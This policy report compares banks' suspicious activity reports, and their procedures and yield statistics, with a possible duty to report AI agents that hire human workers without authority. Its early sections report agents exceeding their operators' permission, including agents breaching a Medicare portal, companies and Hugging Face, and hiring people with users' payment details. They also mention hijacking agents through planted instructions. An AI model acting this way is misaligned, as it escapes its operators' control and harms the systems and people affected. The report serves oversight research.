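# Suspicious Activity Reports in Finance as a Model for Flagging AI-Directed Work

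## What is the proposal, and what does it borrow from banking?

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or other financial firm must send to the government about activity it suspects is criminal. Many countries call it a suspicious transaction report. Since 2023 several researchers and commentators have suggested similar rules for firms that sell computing power or AI services. A further step would be to extend the duty to freelance platforms and their workers, who would have to tell a public body if they suspected that a client was an AI system acting without authority.

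Suppose a worker on a gig platform accepts a small job photographing the entrance and loading bay of an office building. The client's account has a name and a valid payment card, but the listing does not explain what the pictures are for. The worker has no good way to tell who or what is behind the account. It could be a property agent, or a stalker who has split the surveillance of one person into errands so small that no worker sees the whole, a case that JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* examines in some detail. It could also be an AI system that its owner had given a quite different job, and that hired a photographer without anyone's agreement.

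Software cannot walk into a building, and it needs servers and accounts to run on. But it can pay people and firms to do or provide these things, and they may not know whom they are serving. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) argues that an AI system that hires through sites such as Fiverr or Upwork gains whatever abilities its workers have, from driving a car to smelling whether food has gone off. Krook also expects the workers' criminal liability to depend on what they knew, under the innocent agent principle. If that is right, the law gives workers little reason to ask questions. Some of this hiring already happens. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (2026) found that 72 of 779 task listings had labels or other data pointing to an agent or bot as the client. Nearly all 72 were on a site called RentAHuman.

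### Money laundering and the duty on banks

People who make money from crime need to be able to spend it. Money laundering disguises criminal proceeds so that they seem to come from a legal source, as FinCEN's *What is money laundering?* explains. FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the part of the US Treasury that collects suspicious activity reports. Laundering is a separate crime from the drug deal or fraud that produced the money.

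Banks are often the first to see such money move, so the law requires them to report their suspicions. In the United States, this duty is based on the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, since amended. *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* (2011), in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires every bank to report to the Treasury any suspicious transaction "relevant to a possible violation of law or regulation". Under the main test in the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a bank must report transactions that total $5,000 or more if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that they may involve laundering or other illegal activity. The bank must have some possible crime in mind but does not have to prove it.

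Banks also carry out know-your-customer (KYC) checks to establish who a customer is, before or during the business relationship, because a report that identifies no one is of little use. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit, a government body that passes them to investigators. In the United States, this is FinCEN. The rules on anti-money-laundering programmes also cover casinos, insurers, securities brokers, dealers in precious metals and other firms listed in FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026).

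Wheeler (2026) points out in *Regulating tech companies like banks* that regulators fine a bank because its programme for catching launderers was inadequate, not because it missed one launderer. FinCEN fined TD Bank $1.3 billion on that ground in 2024, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paid $3.4 billion after filing no suspicious activity reports.

### Agents, and agents without authority

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions, such as posting a job or renting a server, with little or no human direction at each step. An AI-directed task is work that a person does on instructions that an AI agent wrote and sent, whether or not a human is ultimately in charge of the agent. An unauthorised agent is an AI agent that goes beyond what its operator permitted, or that no operator controls.

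A task sent by an AI is not necessarily unauthorised, since many such tasks presumably come from agents doing just what somebody asked. In February 2026 an agent on RentAHuman offered to pay anyone who would meet "my human David" at the door of Soho House in Barcelona at 19:30 with a cold Pepsi. Krook reproduces the listing to illustrate a site full of experiments and jokes. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) classifies 303 listings from the same site, and both coders marked what is evidently the same errand as relevant to security.

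Mehta and Deshkumar distinguish three cases by who supplies the intent. In the first, a person uses an agent to automate fraud. They found direct evidence of this on the marketplace, such as offers to pay for email accounts in bulk. In the second, an agent uses the marketplace in ways its owner did not anticipate or approve. They have only suggestive evidence of this, including a coding assistant's account that posted software jobs, and they could not rule out a person behind it. In the third, which they did not observe, an outsider hijacks an agent by planting instructions in material it reads.

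The evidence that agents exceed their authority is firmer in other settings. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that an OpenAI agent breached the statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and that Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test run by an outside laboratory. But these were computer break-ins, and neither account mentions an agent hiring anyone.

### The analogy, part by part

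Each part of the banking system has a nearest counterpart in AI-directed work, though several of the counterparts do not yet exist.

| Part | In banking | In AI-directed work | State of the counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (the reporting party) | A bank or other financial firm with compliance staff | A freelance platform, worker, cloud provider or AI company | Disputed: the candidates differ greatly in what they can see, and a worker has no compliance staff |
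| Customer | A person or company with a legal identity | The account holder, or the agent that uses the account | Disputed: an agent has no legal identity, and the account holder may know nothing of the task |
| Transaction | A deposit, transfer or withdrawal | A task posted, a server rented, an account opened | Present, though the sums are often tiny |
| Crime suspected | Money laundering or another offence | An agent acting without authority | **Missing**: taking instructions from an AI is not a crime |
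| Report | A suspicious activity report | A report that a client seems to be an unauthorised agent | Missing as a legal duty |
| Receiving body | A financial intelligence unit, such as FinCEN | No obvious body | Missing: some public bodies take reports of AI incidents, which are a different thing |
| Penalty | Fines for an inadequate programme | Fines for a platform or provider that does not look | Missing, and disputed for individual workers |

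The gap in the row on crime is the hardest to fill. When a bank reports a customer, it suspects an offence, even if it cannot say which one. A worker who photographs a building for an AI agent commits no offence by taking its instructions, and the agent cannot commit one because the law does not treat it as a person. Even when an agent clearly causes harm, there may be no offender. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that no clear responsible party can be found when an AI system acts by itself.

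Lawmakers could limit reports to tasks that look criminal whoever sent them, such as a request for a hundred email accounts. That stays close to banking, but it would not cover the photograph of the loading bay. They could instead make the lack of authority reportable in itself, but firms would then have to report people and companies for conduct that breaks no law. Banks report many customers who turn out to be innocent, but the ground for reporting them is still a possible offence.

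A platform also can't easily tell whether an agent lacks authority, because that depends on what the operator told it to do, and the platform sees only the listing and the account. The closer comparison in banking is arguably a stolen card, where the account holder is the likely victim and a phone call often settles the matter. With a suspicious activity report, the bank must keep the report secret from the customer it concerns. If a platform followed the same rule with an unauthorised agent, it couldn't ask the operator, who is best placed to say that they never requested the work. But a dishonest operator would answer the same phone call by saying that nothing was wrong.

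The size of the payment doesn't help much either. Under this test, banks don't have to examine transactions below $5,000. On RentAHuman, Mehta and Deshkumar found a median price of $25 per worker and, apart from two joke listings, nothing above $1,000. A floor near $5,000 would therefore exclude almost all of these jobs.

### Client reports, incident reports and identity checks

Discussions of AI oversight often run together three duties that banking and safety law keep apart.

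In a client report, the kind that banks file, a firm tells the government that it suspects somebody else, often before anyone knows of any harm. In the example of the photographs, the platform or the worker would report the account that posted the job.

In an incident report, the developer of an AI system reports what that system did. Most new AI reporting laws require this kind of report. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours. Fischer and Presta, who describe these deadlines, find that no case of an agent breaking out has yet clearly met the states' definition. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents"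 to its AI Office. OpenAI did so after its agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face, though it is unclear whether the Act required it to.

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad federal requirement that US developers disclose dangerous behaviour by their models. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June 2026 bill that would create one, giving developers seven days from discovery to file and letting the Commerce Department decide which models the rule covered. None of this would do much about the photographer, because the developer may never learn that its model hired anybody, and a picture of a loading bay is not a critical safety incident.

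An identity check happens in advance and may never lead to a report. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose that cloud companies verify their largest AI customers. They mention in a footnote that such checks could keep a rogue AI system from renting computers, since the customer would have to be a legitimate legal entity. That would stop an agent with no human account behind it. It would do less about an agent that exceeds its instructions while using its owner's account, because the owner's name and card are real. According to Krook, agents usually hire people using card details or a login provided by the user. People will also sell verified identities. One listing in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform.

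In banking, the identity check supplies the name for the client report. With an unauthorised agent, that name may belong to someone who has done nothing wrong, so a platform could complete every check and still have no culprit to report.

### Who has made the comparison, and about whom

Egan and Heim borrowed from banking to let the US government see who is developing the most powerful models and to close gaps in its export controls. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points to banks' deeper inquiries into higher-risk customers as an example for companies that rent out computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would require those companies to report suspicious activity to oversight bodies, with sanctioned organisations and anonymous developers in mind. In *Beyond Training* (2026), Ansari considers financial transaction monitoring the closest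 of three existing models for governing AI systems in use.

de Mello Barreto (2025), in *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, treats the Bank Secrecy Act as a precedent for keeping records on users who might seek help with a pathogen or a cyberattack. Wheeler comes nearest to moving the whole system across. AI companies would check the identity of their heavy users, watch for misuse such as fraud or the writing of malware, and send "suspicious usage reports" to a single agency, while inspectors checked that the watching worked. The borrowing in Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, is narrower, an existing platform for financial regulators through which states could pass each other developers' safety reports.

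These proposals are mostly about people and organisations that misuse AI. De Mello Barreto names loss of human control as a separate risk but does not address it. Wheeler's example is a criminal who used an AI coding tool for extortion, and Egan and Heim mention rogue systems in only one footnote. The writers who discuss agents that exceed their instructions prefer other remedies. Krook wants to change the criminal liability of users, workers and developers. Mehta and Deshkumar want accurate labels on listings, automatic screening, warnings to workers, and human approval before an agent posts a risky task. They do not propose reports to the government. A duty to report unauthorised agents would therefore apply a remedy designed for human wrongdoers to cases where the wrongdoer may not be a person.

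## How is a suspicious activity report made and used?

### From cash reports to suspicion

After Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, the Treasury required banks to file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposited or withdrew more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. This rule is still in force, and a clerk can apply it without forming an opinion of the customer. The Act did not at first require banks to judge whether customers were suspicious.

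A customer who knows that banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 can stay under that limit. Someone with $45,000 in cash can deposit $9,000 on each of five days, and the bank has no cash report to file. Regulators call this structuring, and Congress made it a crime in 1986, whether or not the cash came from crime. *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (FinCEN, 2025) defines structuring as arranging cash transactions for the purpose of avoiding the report, whatever the amounts and however many days or banks are used.

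A lower limit would not have helped much, since customers could have split their cash into smaller sums. Reporting everyone who deposits a little under $10,000 doesn't make sense either, because a busy restaurant may take in $9,500 on an ordinary Saturday. FinCEN says that deposits near the limit don't require a suspicious activity report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is avoiding the cash report, so somebody has to look at the pattern of deposits and judge its purpose.

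Before 1992, banks reported suspected crimes on criminal referral forms. That year, the Annunzio-Wylie Act replaced these with suspicious activity reports because, according to FinCEN's timeline of the law, investigators needed more information on suspicious transactions. The Act also barred banks from telling customers about a report and protected the banks from lawsuits over it. In 1996 the government introduced a single form, which banks sent to FinCEN instead of sending copies to several agencies. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress and the Treasury extended the duty to report to many other firms, including securities brokers and insurers. Investment advisers are due to be added next, but FinCEN has postponed their start date until January 2028.

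Lawmakers would face the same choice with AI-directed tasks. A fixed rule might require a platform to report every job that arrives through its channel for agents, but an agent could avoid this by using the ordinary website. A rule based on suspicion is harder to avoid but also harder to apply.

### What a bank must report

The legal test for reporting includes the words "has reason to suspect", which cover facts that should have made a bank suspicious even if nobody there considered them. A careless bank therefore can't escape the duty to report by not looking.

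The Code of Federal Regulations lists three grounds for suspicion. The first is that the money may come from crime, or the customer may be trying to hide where it came from. The second is that the customer may be trying to evade the Bank Secrecy Act, as in structuring. The third is that the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for that customer, and the bank has examined the facts and knows of no reasonable explanation. This last ground is closest to the case of an unauthorised agent, where the owner's account suddenly shows new kinds of activity.

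The dollar thresholds for reporting by banks, which FFIEC lists, depend on what the bank suspects and whether it can name a suspect. The eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, lists a lower threshold for money services businesses, such as firms that send money abroad for customers.

| What the firm suspects | Report required from |
|---|---|
| Abuse by an insider, such as theft by an employee | Any amount |
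| A crime, with an identifiable suspect | $5,000 |
| A crime, with no suspect | $25,000 |
| Laundering, evasion of the Act, or a transaction with no reasonable explanation | $5,000 |
| The same, at a money services business | $2,000 |

These amounts are totals, so ten linked payments of $500 reach the $5,000 threshold. At the typical RentAHuman price, a client would have to post about 200 linked jobs to reach it. A bank can also choose to report smaller amounts.

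### One case, from alert to filing

Suppose a furniture repair shop has banked with the same US bank for six years and usually deposits about $2,000 in cash a week. In the first two weeks of March 2026, its owner makes eight cash deposits of between $8,800 and $9,600, totaling about $74,000, on eight different days and at three branches. No deposit is large enough to require a cash report. The owner then wires most of the money to a foreign company that the shop has never paid before.

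Many banks run software that searches each day's transactions for patterns like this. The FFIEC mentions filters for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and for smaller ones that add up, such as repeated $3,000 transactions that total $30,000 within 15 days. More elaborate systems compare customers with their own past behaviour or with similar businesses. Employees can also refer customers, and small banks may rely more on these referrals than on software. In this case, the software raises an alert on 16 March.

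The alert goes to an analyst, who checks what the shop told the bank about its business and looks through its past transactions. The analyst may also search the internet for the foreign company. Many alerts have an innocent cause, such as an inheritance or the sale of a house. Here, the bank asks the owner where the cash came from, and he says he sold some old stock but has no paperwork. A cashier remembers him asking how much he could pay in without filling in a form. On 24 March, the analyst concludes that the deposits are suspicious.

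The bank has until 23 April to file. This 30-day period starts when the analyst reaches a conclusion, not when the alert is raised. If the bank had no suspect, it could take up to 30 more days to find one. Regulators set no fixed limit for the review, requiring only that it take a "reasonable period of time", so a report can arrive well over a month after the transaction. In urgent cases, such as ongoing laundering, the bank must also phone the police or another suitable agency immediately.

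An officer or a committee makes the final decision on whether to file, which FFIEC calls "an inherently subjective judgment". The examiners' manual still tells banks to record why they decided not to file, but FinCEN said in October 2025 that no rule requires this and that a short statement is usually enough for a bank that chooses to do so. Examiners mainly check whether the bank has a sound way of deciding. They should not criticise it for failing to file one report unless the failure was significant or the bank acted in bad faith.

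In this case the bank files a report. The form has boxes for names, dates, amounts and types of suspicious activity. The filing system rejects the form if certain boxes are empty, although the bank can tick "unknown". The most important part is the narrative, in which the bank explains in its own words what happened and why it seems suspicious. For the repair shop, this would cover the deposits, the usual takings, the transfer abroad, the owner's answer and the question he asked the cashier. The bank can attach a spreadsheet of transactions but can't use it in place of the explanation. FinCEN also asks banks to include specific key terms for certain kinds of crime, which makes related reports easier to find.

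This procedure does not stop the money from moving. The transfer abroad probably went through before the analyst saw the alert, and filing a report does not freeze the account. The bank decides whether to close the account, though the police may ask it in writing to keep the account open so that they can watch it. If the deposits continue, the bank can follow FinCEN's optional timetable and file a second report covering the next 90 days. Here, that period would end on 22 July and the report would be due on 21 August.

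Such delays are tolerable in banking because launderers tend to come back and bank records last for years. They would suit AI-directed tasks less well, because a worker can photograph a loading bay in an afternoon and the task listing may be gone the next day. Unless the platform kept good records, a report filed a month later would be of little use to an investigator.

### The rules that keep banks reporting

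A bank usually gains nothing by reporting its own customer, so the law penalizes failure to report. The Bank Secrecy Act allows a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation, or up to $100,000 if the transaction was large enough, before adjustment for inflation. Individuals can go to prison for up to five years. When a bank fails to maintain proper procedures, each day at each branch can count as a separate violation, so a large bank that neglects its monitoring for years can face a fine on the scale of TD Bank's.

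The law also removes much of the risk of reporting. Under the safe harbour, customers can't successfully sue a bank or its staff for making a report or for not telling them about it. FFIEC notes that this protection applies even if the bank had promised confidentiality in a contract, and that it covers voluntary reports below the thresholds. Federal appeals courts disagree on whether the bank must have suspected a violation in good faith. The Eleventh Circuit held that it must in *Lopez v. First Union* (1997), while the Second Circuit found no such condition in *Lee v. Bankers Trust* (1999). Under either ruling, a bank in doubt risks much more by not filing than by filing. The safe harbour covers only financial institutions and their staff, so a freelance platform or worker would need a new law for the same protection.

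Reports are also secret. A bank may not reveal whether it has filed one. If a court orders a bank to produce a report in a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN. The bank must tell its board of directors about its reports, but should exclude any director who is a suspect. Officials who read reports must also keep them secret. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with four other regulators, gives three reasons: a leak could warn the suspect, discourage banks from reporting, or endanger the people who filed the report.

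However, the secrecy covers the report, not the facts behind it. Banks had told regulators they were unsure what they could say to customers whose transactions looked fraudulent. FinCEN and the other regulators confirmed that a bank may ask what a transaction is for or where the money came from, and may say that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud. The bank can't reveal that a report exists, although an experienced customer might guess.

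This makes the rule less of an obstacle for AI-directed tasks than it first appears. A platform could ask an account holder "Did you post this job?" and still keep any report secret. Banks may also warn customers who could be acting as money mules, people who pass on criminal money, sometimes without knowing it is criminal. A platform could similarly warn a worker whose client seemed suspicious.

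Banks must also run a programme to look for suspicious transactions, rather than wait for them to come to their attention. The programme includes written procedures, a responsible officer, staff training and independent testing. Someone other than the monitoring system's designers should check that its filters work. For example, a bank might find that its filter for structuring responds only when cash deposits exceed $10,000 in a day, and so misses the customers it is meant to catch, who keep their deposits below that amount. FFIEC accepts that no bank can detect every illegal transaction. FinCEN (2026) has proposed a rule that would let firms put more of their effort into higher-risk areas.

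This duty may be the hardest to carry over. A platform could set up filters and hire analysts, but a worker who takes a few jobs a week sees only the listing. A bank can also compare a transaction with years of the customer's history, whereas a platform may be dealing with an account opened that morning.

### What happens to the report

Banks send their reports to FinCEN electronically, and FinCEN adds them to a central database. Otto (2026), in *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline*, describes how investigators use the database in criminal, tax and national security cases. Most reports do not lead to a case straight away. They stay in the database until an investigator searches for a name, address or account number. A detective looking into a burglary ring might find the repair shop's owner this way two years later.

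When that happens, the detective can ask the bank for the documents supporting the report. The bank must keep them for five years and give them to the police or regulators on request, without a subpoena. Investigators generally treat the report as a lead and build their case on the bank's records and other evidence. The owner may never learn that the bank reported him.

A central database also shows when different investigators are interested in the same person. Freis, a former director of FinCEN, said in a speech that 42 federal agencies had staff with access to its systems on site. FinCEN received an alert when more than one agency searched for the same subject, and had put agencies in touch with each other over 1,000 times in the previous year. No bank could have done this, because a bank sees only its own customers. Similarly, if an agent split a project between several freelance platforms,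 each platform would see only its own part.

Some officials read reports even when they have no related case. In many of the 94 federal court districts, review teams go through new reports about people and businesses in their area, often once a month. The teams usually include federal prosecutors and criminal investigators from the Internal Revenue Service, along with other federal agents and local police. They pick the reports that seem worth pursuing and agree on who will take each one. A team might notice that the repair shop's owner appears in reports from two other banks, or that one of its members is already investigating him.

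Storing so many reports in one database creates a security risk. In November 2026, FinCEN announced that somebody had broken into some of its systems. *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that investigators had found no evidence of a breach of the reports database. According to *FinCEN hack* (Constantin, 2026), the service that large filers use to submit reports in batches stopped working on 18 November, though FinCEN has not said whether the intrusion was the cause. FinCEN gave those filers until 30 December to submit reports due on or after 18 November. In the meantime, banks still had to watch for suspicious transactions, and could call a hotline if a report was urgent.

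A body that collected reports on unauthorised agents would need to take this risk at least as seriously. Some AI agents have already broken into government and company systems, and an agent that could read the reports could identify which of its accounts were under suspicion.

### Asking first: the British procedure

In the United Kingdom, a report can stop a transaction before it happens. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank or other firm commits an offence if it helps somebody move money that it knows or suspects comes from crime, and individuals can get up to 14 years in prison. The firm has a defence if it first reports its suspicion to the National Crime Agency's financial intelligence unit and gets consent to go ahead. The agency calls this a request for a defence against money laundering.

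Suppose a British solicitor is about to complete a house purchase and begins to suspect that the buyer's deposit came from fraud. The solicitor asks the agency for consent to proceed and holds the money. If the agency doesn't reply within seven working days, the solicitor can treat this as consent. If it refuses, the solicitor must wait another 31 days, during which the police can ask a court to freeze the money. A court can also extend the wait by up to 186 more days in total. Consent protects the solicitor from prosecution for laundering if the purchase goes ahead, but it does not mean that the money is legitimate.

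A report requires only a low level of suspicion. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a person must think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility that the relevant facts exist. A vague feeling of unease is not enough, but the firm doesn't need solid evidence.

This can seriously harm customers. The firm must not tip them off, so their payments may be held up for days without their learning why. Jayesh Shah, a businessman, sued HSBC after it delayed four of his transfers in 2006 and 2007 while it sought consent. He said the delays led the authorities in Zimbabwe to seize his assets, and that he lost more than $300 million. The High Court ruled for the bank in 2012 because its staff had genuinely been suspicious.

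This procedure is attractive for AI-directed tasks because somebody could review a job before a worker carried it out. The photographer would stay at home until the platform had an answer. But seven working days is too long for many gig jobs, so holding them would amount to refusing them. The agent that requested a cold Pepsi delivery at 19:30, for example, would have had no use for an answer the following week.

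A platform also has less reason to ask for consent. The British solicitor needs consent because going ahead without it could be a crime, whereas a platform that passes on an AI agent's instructions usually commits no offence. If the platform has doubts about a $25 errand, it can take the listing down.

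## How many reports are filed, and what do they achieve?

American financial firms file between four and five million suspicious activity reports a year. Critics use official data to calculate that hardly any lead to an arrest, while FinCEN uses the same data to point out that investigators search its database tens of millions of times a year.

### Two totals for the same reports

Firms filed more than 4.1 million reports in calendar 2025, almost 8% more than in 2024, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), which cites FinCEN's statistics. But FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* gives higher totals of 4.7 million for fiscal 2024 and 4.8 million for fiscal 2025. The different reporting periods can't explain the gap. The US fiscal year ends in September, three months before the calendar year, and filings have been rising,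 so the calendar-year total should be higher.

Most of the gap probably comes from continuing reports, like the second one the bank would file in August if the repair shop's deposits kept coming. Butler (2026) explains in *More SARs, not better ones* that the 4.1 million covers only original reports. Continuing reports make up roughly 15% of all filings, and corrected ones add about 5%.

Older figures support this explanation. FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2020) counts 2,751,694 reports for 2019 and describes about 85% of them, or 2.34 million, as original. *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives "more than 2.3 million" for the same year. The two totals for 2025 are in almost the same proportion.

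FinCEN's 2019 total of 2.75 million included continuing reports, so Butler overstates in claiming that every figure FinCEN has published leaves them out. FinCEN gives each corrected report a new identification number, and its public statistics count reports by that number, according to FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Report Statistics (SAR Stats)* (2020). Some corrected reports may therefore be in the smaller total as well as the larger one.

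| Period | Reports | Source | Continuing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 2019 | 2.3 million | GAO | Apparently left out |
| Calendar 2019 | 2.75 million | FinCEN | Included |
| Calendar 2022 | 4.37 million | FinCEN | Apparently included |
| Fiscal 2024 | 4.7 million | FinCEN | Apparently included |
| Fiscal 2025 | 4.8 million | FinCEN | Apparently included |
| Calendar 2025 | 4.1 million | Forvis Mazars | Apparently left out |

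The trend also depends on which total is used. The smaller count grew by 8% in its latest year and the larger one by about 2%. The larger count rose by 59% between 2019 and 2022 and has grown more slowly since. Neither total equals the number of suspects, because several reports can concern one customer and one report can name several people.

A few very large firms dominate both totals. FinCEN found that in 2019, ten of the 12,148 firms that filed any reports submitted nearly half of them, while more than half of the firms filed fewer than ten each. A new policy at one big bank can therefore change the national figure. One site's policy could have a similar effect on reports about AI-directed tasks, since nearly all the listings that researchers have traced to agents were on RentAHuman.

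Most reports are short. In 2019, the narrative was half a page or less in 44% of reports, and between half a page and a page in another 39%. According to FinCEN, firms ticked the box for money laundering on about 2 million reports in fiscal 2025, fraud on 1.8 million and structuring on 1.25 million. Firms can tick several boxes on one report.

In the early 2020s, the UK's National Crime Agency received roughly 850,000 to 900,000 reports a year, which is close to the American rate per head. EU totals are harder to interpret because member states count different things. The Netherlands, for example, collects reports of "unusual" transactions, a broader category than suspicious ones. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the total at almost a million in 2014, when the UK was still a member. About two thirds of those reports came from the UK and the Netherlands.

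### The older estimates: 4% and 10%

The yield of a reporting system is the share of reports that contribute to a stated result. Yield can vary greatly depending on the result chosen, but people often quote two older estimates without naming the result.

In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, published a survey of 19 institutions that had filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports in the previous year. At the median institution, about 4% of reports led to a follow-up from law enforcement, such as a request for documents. The 4% figure excludes reports that investigators read without contacting the bank, and reports that became useful only years later. However, a follow-up does not necessarily lead to a conviction.

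Europol estimated in 2017 that authorities in the EU investigated about 10% of the reports they received further. Further investigation is a different outcome from a call to the bank, and the reports themselves differed between countries, so these figures don't show that European reports were more than twice as useful as American ones.

American agencies have since published more data, but most of it gives the share of investigations that involve a report, rather than the share of reports that lead to an investigation.

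### One arrest for every 4,800 reports

*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a much lower yield. Anthony divides 5,957 arrests by 28.7 million reports and gets 0.02%, or about one arrest for every 4,800 reports.

The division is correct and both figures come from FinCEN's review, but the 28.7 million includes every kind of report filed under the Bank Secrecy Act. About 21.5 million are cash reports, which banks must file whether or not they suspect anything. Another 1.8 million are declarations of foreign bank accounts. Only 4.8 million are suspicious activity reports. Dividing the arrests by those alone gives 0.12%, or one arrest for every 800 reports. This figure is still rough, because some of the arrests may have involved cash reports and no suspicious activity report.

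Anthony's figure also counts only the FBI's arrests, although FinCEN lets 464 federal, state and local agencies use its search tool. It compares one year's arrests with the same year's reports, but a report may be in the database for years before anyone needs it. It also doesn't account for how many reports go into a single case. Justice Department officials told GAO that they may review more than 100 reports for one investigation and find only some of them useful. Investigators reviewed 16,172 reports for the 37 prosecutions nominated for FinCEN's annual awards, or about 437 per case, though award nominees are not typical cases.

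These problems make the yield look too low, but counting every arrest as a success makes it look too high. FinCEN describes the people arrested only as "tied to" reports, and the FBI might have caught many of them anyway. Anthony knows this and counts them all to give FinCEN the benefit of the doubt.

The 275 investigations in Anthony's title are an estimate for one agency, the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). Anthony estimated how many cases the branch opened in 2025 by averaging earlier years. According to the IRS, the branch actually opened 2,792 cases in fiscal 2025, and 11.7% of them began with a Bank Secrecy Act report. That is about 327 cases, of which about 292 began with a suspicious activity report. Anthony's estimate was close to that, but the title compares one agency's cases with the whole country's reports.

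### How often investigators use the reports

The IRS data look very different when counted by investigation rather than by report. In *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026), the IRS reports that it searched the database in 94% of its cases. In 88.6% of the investigations it opened, the main suspect was the subject of at least one report of some kind. For suspicious activity reports alone, the share was nearly 80% (IRS, 2026).

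These percentages would mean more with a comparison group. Two thirds of the main suspects had a cash report, but the owner of any busy restaurant might have one too. The IRS also doesn't say how many of the reports were filed before its investigation began. A subpoena from investigators can prompt a bank to look more closely at a customer and file a report.

The agency also cites a 98% conviction rate for cases with a report on the main suspect, over fiscal 2023 to 2025. Its conviction rate for all cases in fiscal 2025 was 89%. If both rates used the same definition and period, the cases without a report, roughly one in nine, would have had a conviction rate of only about 20%. More likely, the two rates measure different things. Either way, when nearly every prosecution involves a report, we can't tell from a high conviction rate how much the reports helped.

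The FBI's figures, which FinCEN published by type of investigation, show lower shares.

| FBI programme | Suspects named in suspicious activity reports | Reports naming them | Active investigations linked to a suspicious activity or cash report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex financial crime | 5,257 | 14,167 | 38.8% |
| International terrorism | 279 | 636 | 15.1% |
| Organised crime and drugs | 1,353 | 2,173 | 47.6% |
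| Public corruption | 848 | 1,990 | 27.4% |
| Transnational organised crime | 581 | 1,166 | 32.8% |

If no report appears twice, the five programmes account for 20,132 suspicious activity reports, or about 0.4% of the year's total. This percentage is probably a better guide to yield than the arrest figure, because its numerator and denominator both count reports. But it measures only whether a report named somebody the FBI was investigating.

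FinCEN puts more weight on searches. Authorised users made more than 63.9 million searches in fiscal 2025. Only 2.5 million went through FinCEN's own search tool, and federal agencies with more direct access to the data made the rest. But a search may find nothing, and one case can involve many searches. The IRS made 3.9 million searches in the year it opened 2,792 investigations, or about 1,400 for each new case. Some of those searches were for older cases, but the number is so high that software probably ran many of them in bulk.

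A count of the reports that somebody opened would be more informative. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that between 2014 and 2023, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's portal to open about 5.4% of the cash reports filed in those years. The share for suspicious activity reports is probably higher, since each one gives a reason for suspicion and regional teams read many of the new ones.

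FinCEN also surveys the people who use its search tool. About 1,400 replied in fiscal 2025. Of those who search the data, 91% called it valuable for detecting and deterring crime, and 86% said it had been used to open a new investigation or examination. Anthony objects that investigators will always welcome free information, and that the 86% figure conflicts with the share of IRS cases that began with a report, which was 11.7%.

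The first objection is reasonable, but the second treats a count of investigators as a count of cases. An investigator who opened one case from a report and nine from other sources could truthfully answer yes. Anthony also recounts a story from William Fox, a former director of FinCEN, who was delighted to learn that the FBI used the agency's data. When he asked what for, he was told it was a good place to find a suspect's verified name and address.

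A more basic weakness is that, as FinCEN acknowledges, the survey's response rate was below 80% and nobody had checked whether the people who replied were typical. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found much lower response rates, of 2% to 10%, for the surveys from 2018 to 2022. In GAO's own survey of six federal agencies, reported in *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of staff said they had used Bank Secrecy Act reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The reports are clearly in wide use, even if the share of satisfied users is uncertain.

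### Why agencies can't trace results

In 2021, Congress told the Justice Department to send the Treasury yearly statistics on how often suspicious activity reports contributed to arrests, convictions and other results. The department's first report, in January 2022, contained none of the new statistics because the agencies it asked had not supplied them.

Officials gave GAO several reasons why it is hard to trace how reports are used. One report may lead an investigator to another, and then to bank records that serve as the evidence, but case-tracking systems don't record this chain. The law also doesn't define "use" of a report. A detective who reads one and rules out a suspect has arguably used it, even though no arrest follows. Secrecy makes tracing harder because prosecutors usually don't mention the reports in court documents. Officials thought that reconstructing the links after each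 case would cost too much.

A few agencies keep partial records. The IRS tracks the share of investigations that began with a report, which was 13% in fiscal 2020 and 2021, a little higher than now. The Secret Service counted 313 investigations that used reports in 2020 and 275 in 2021.

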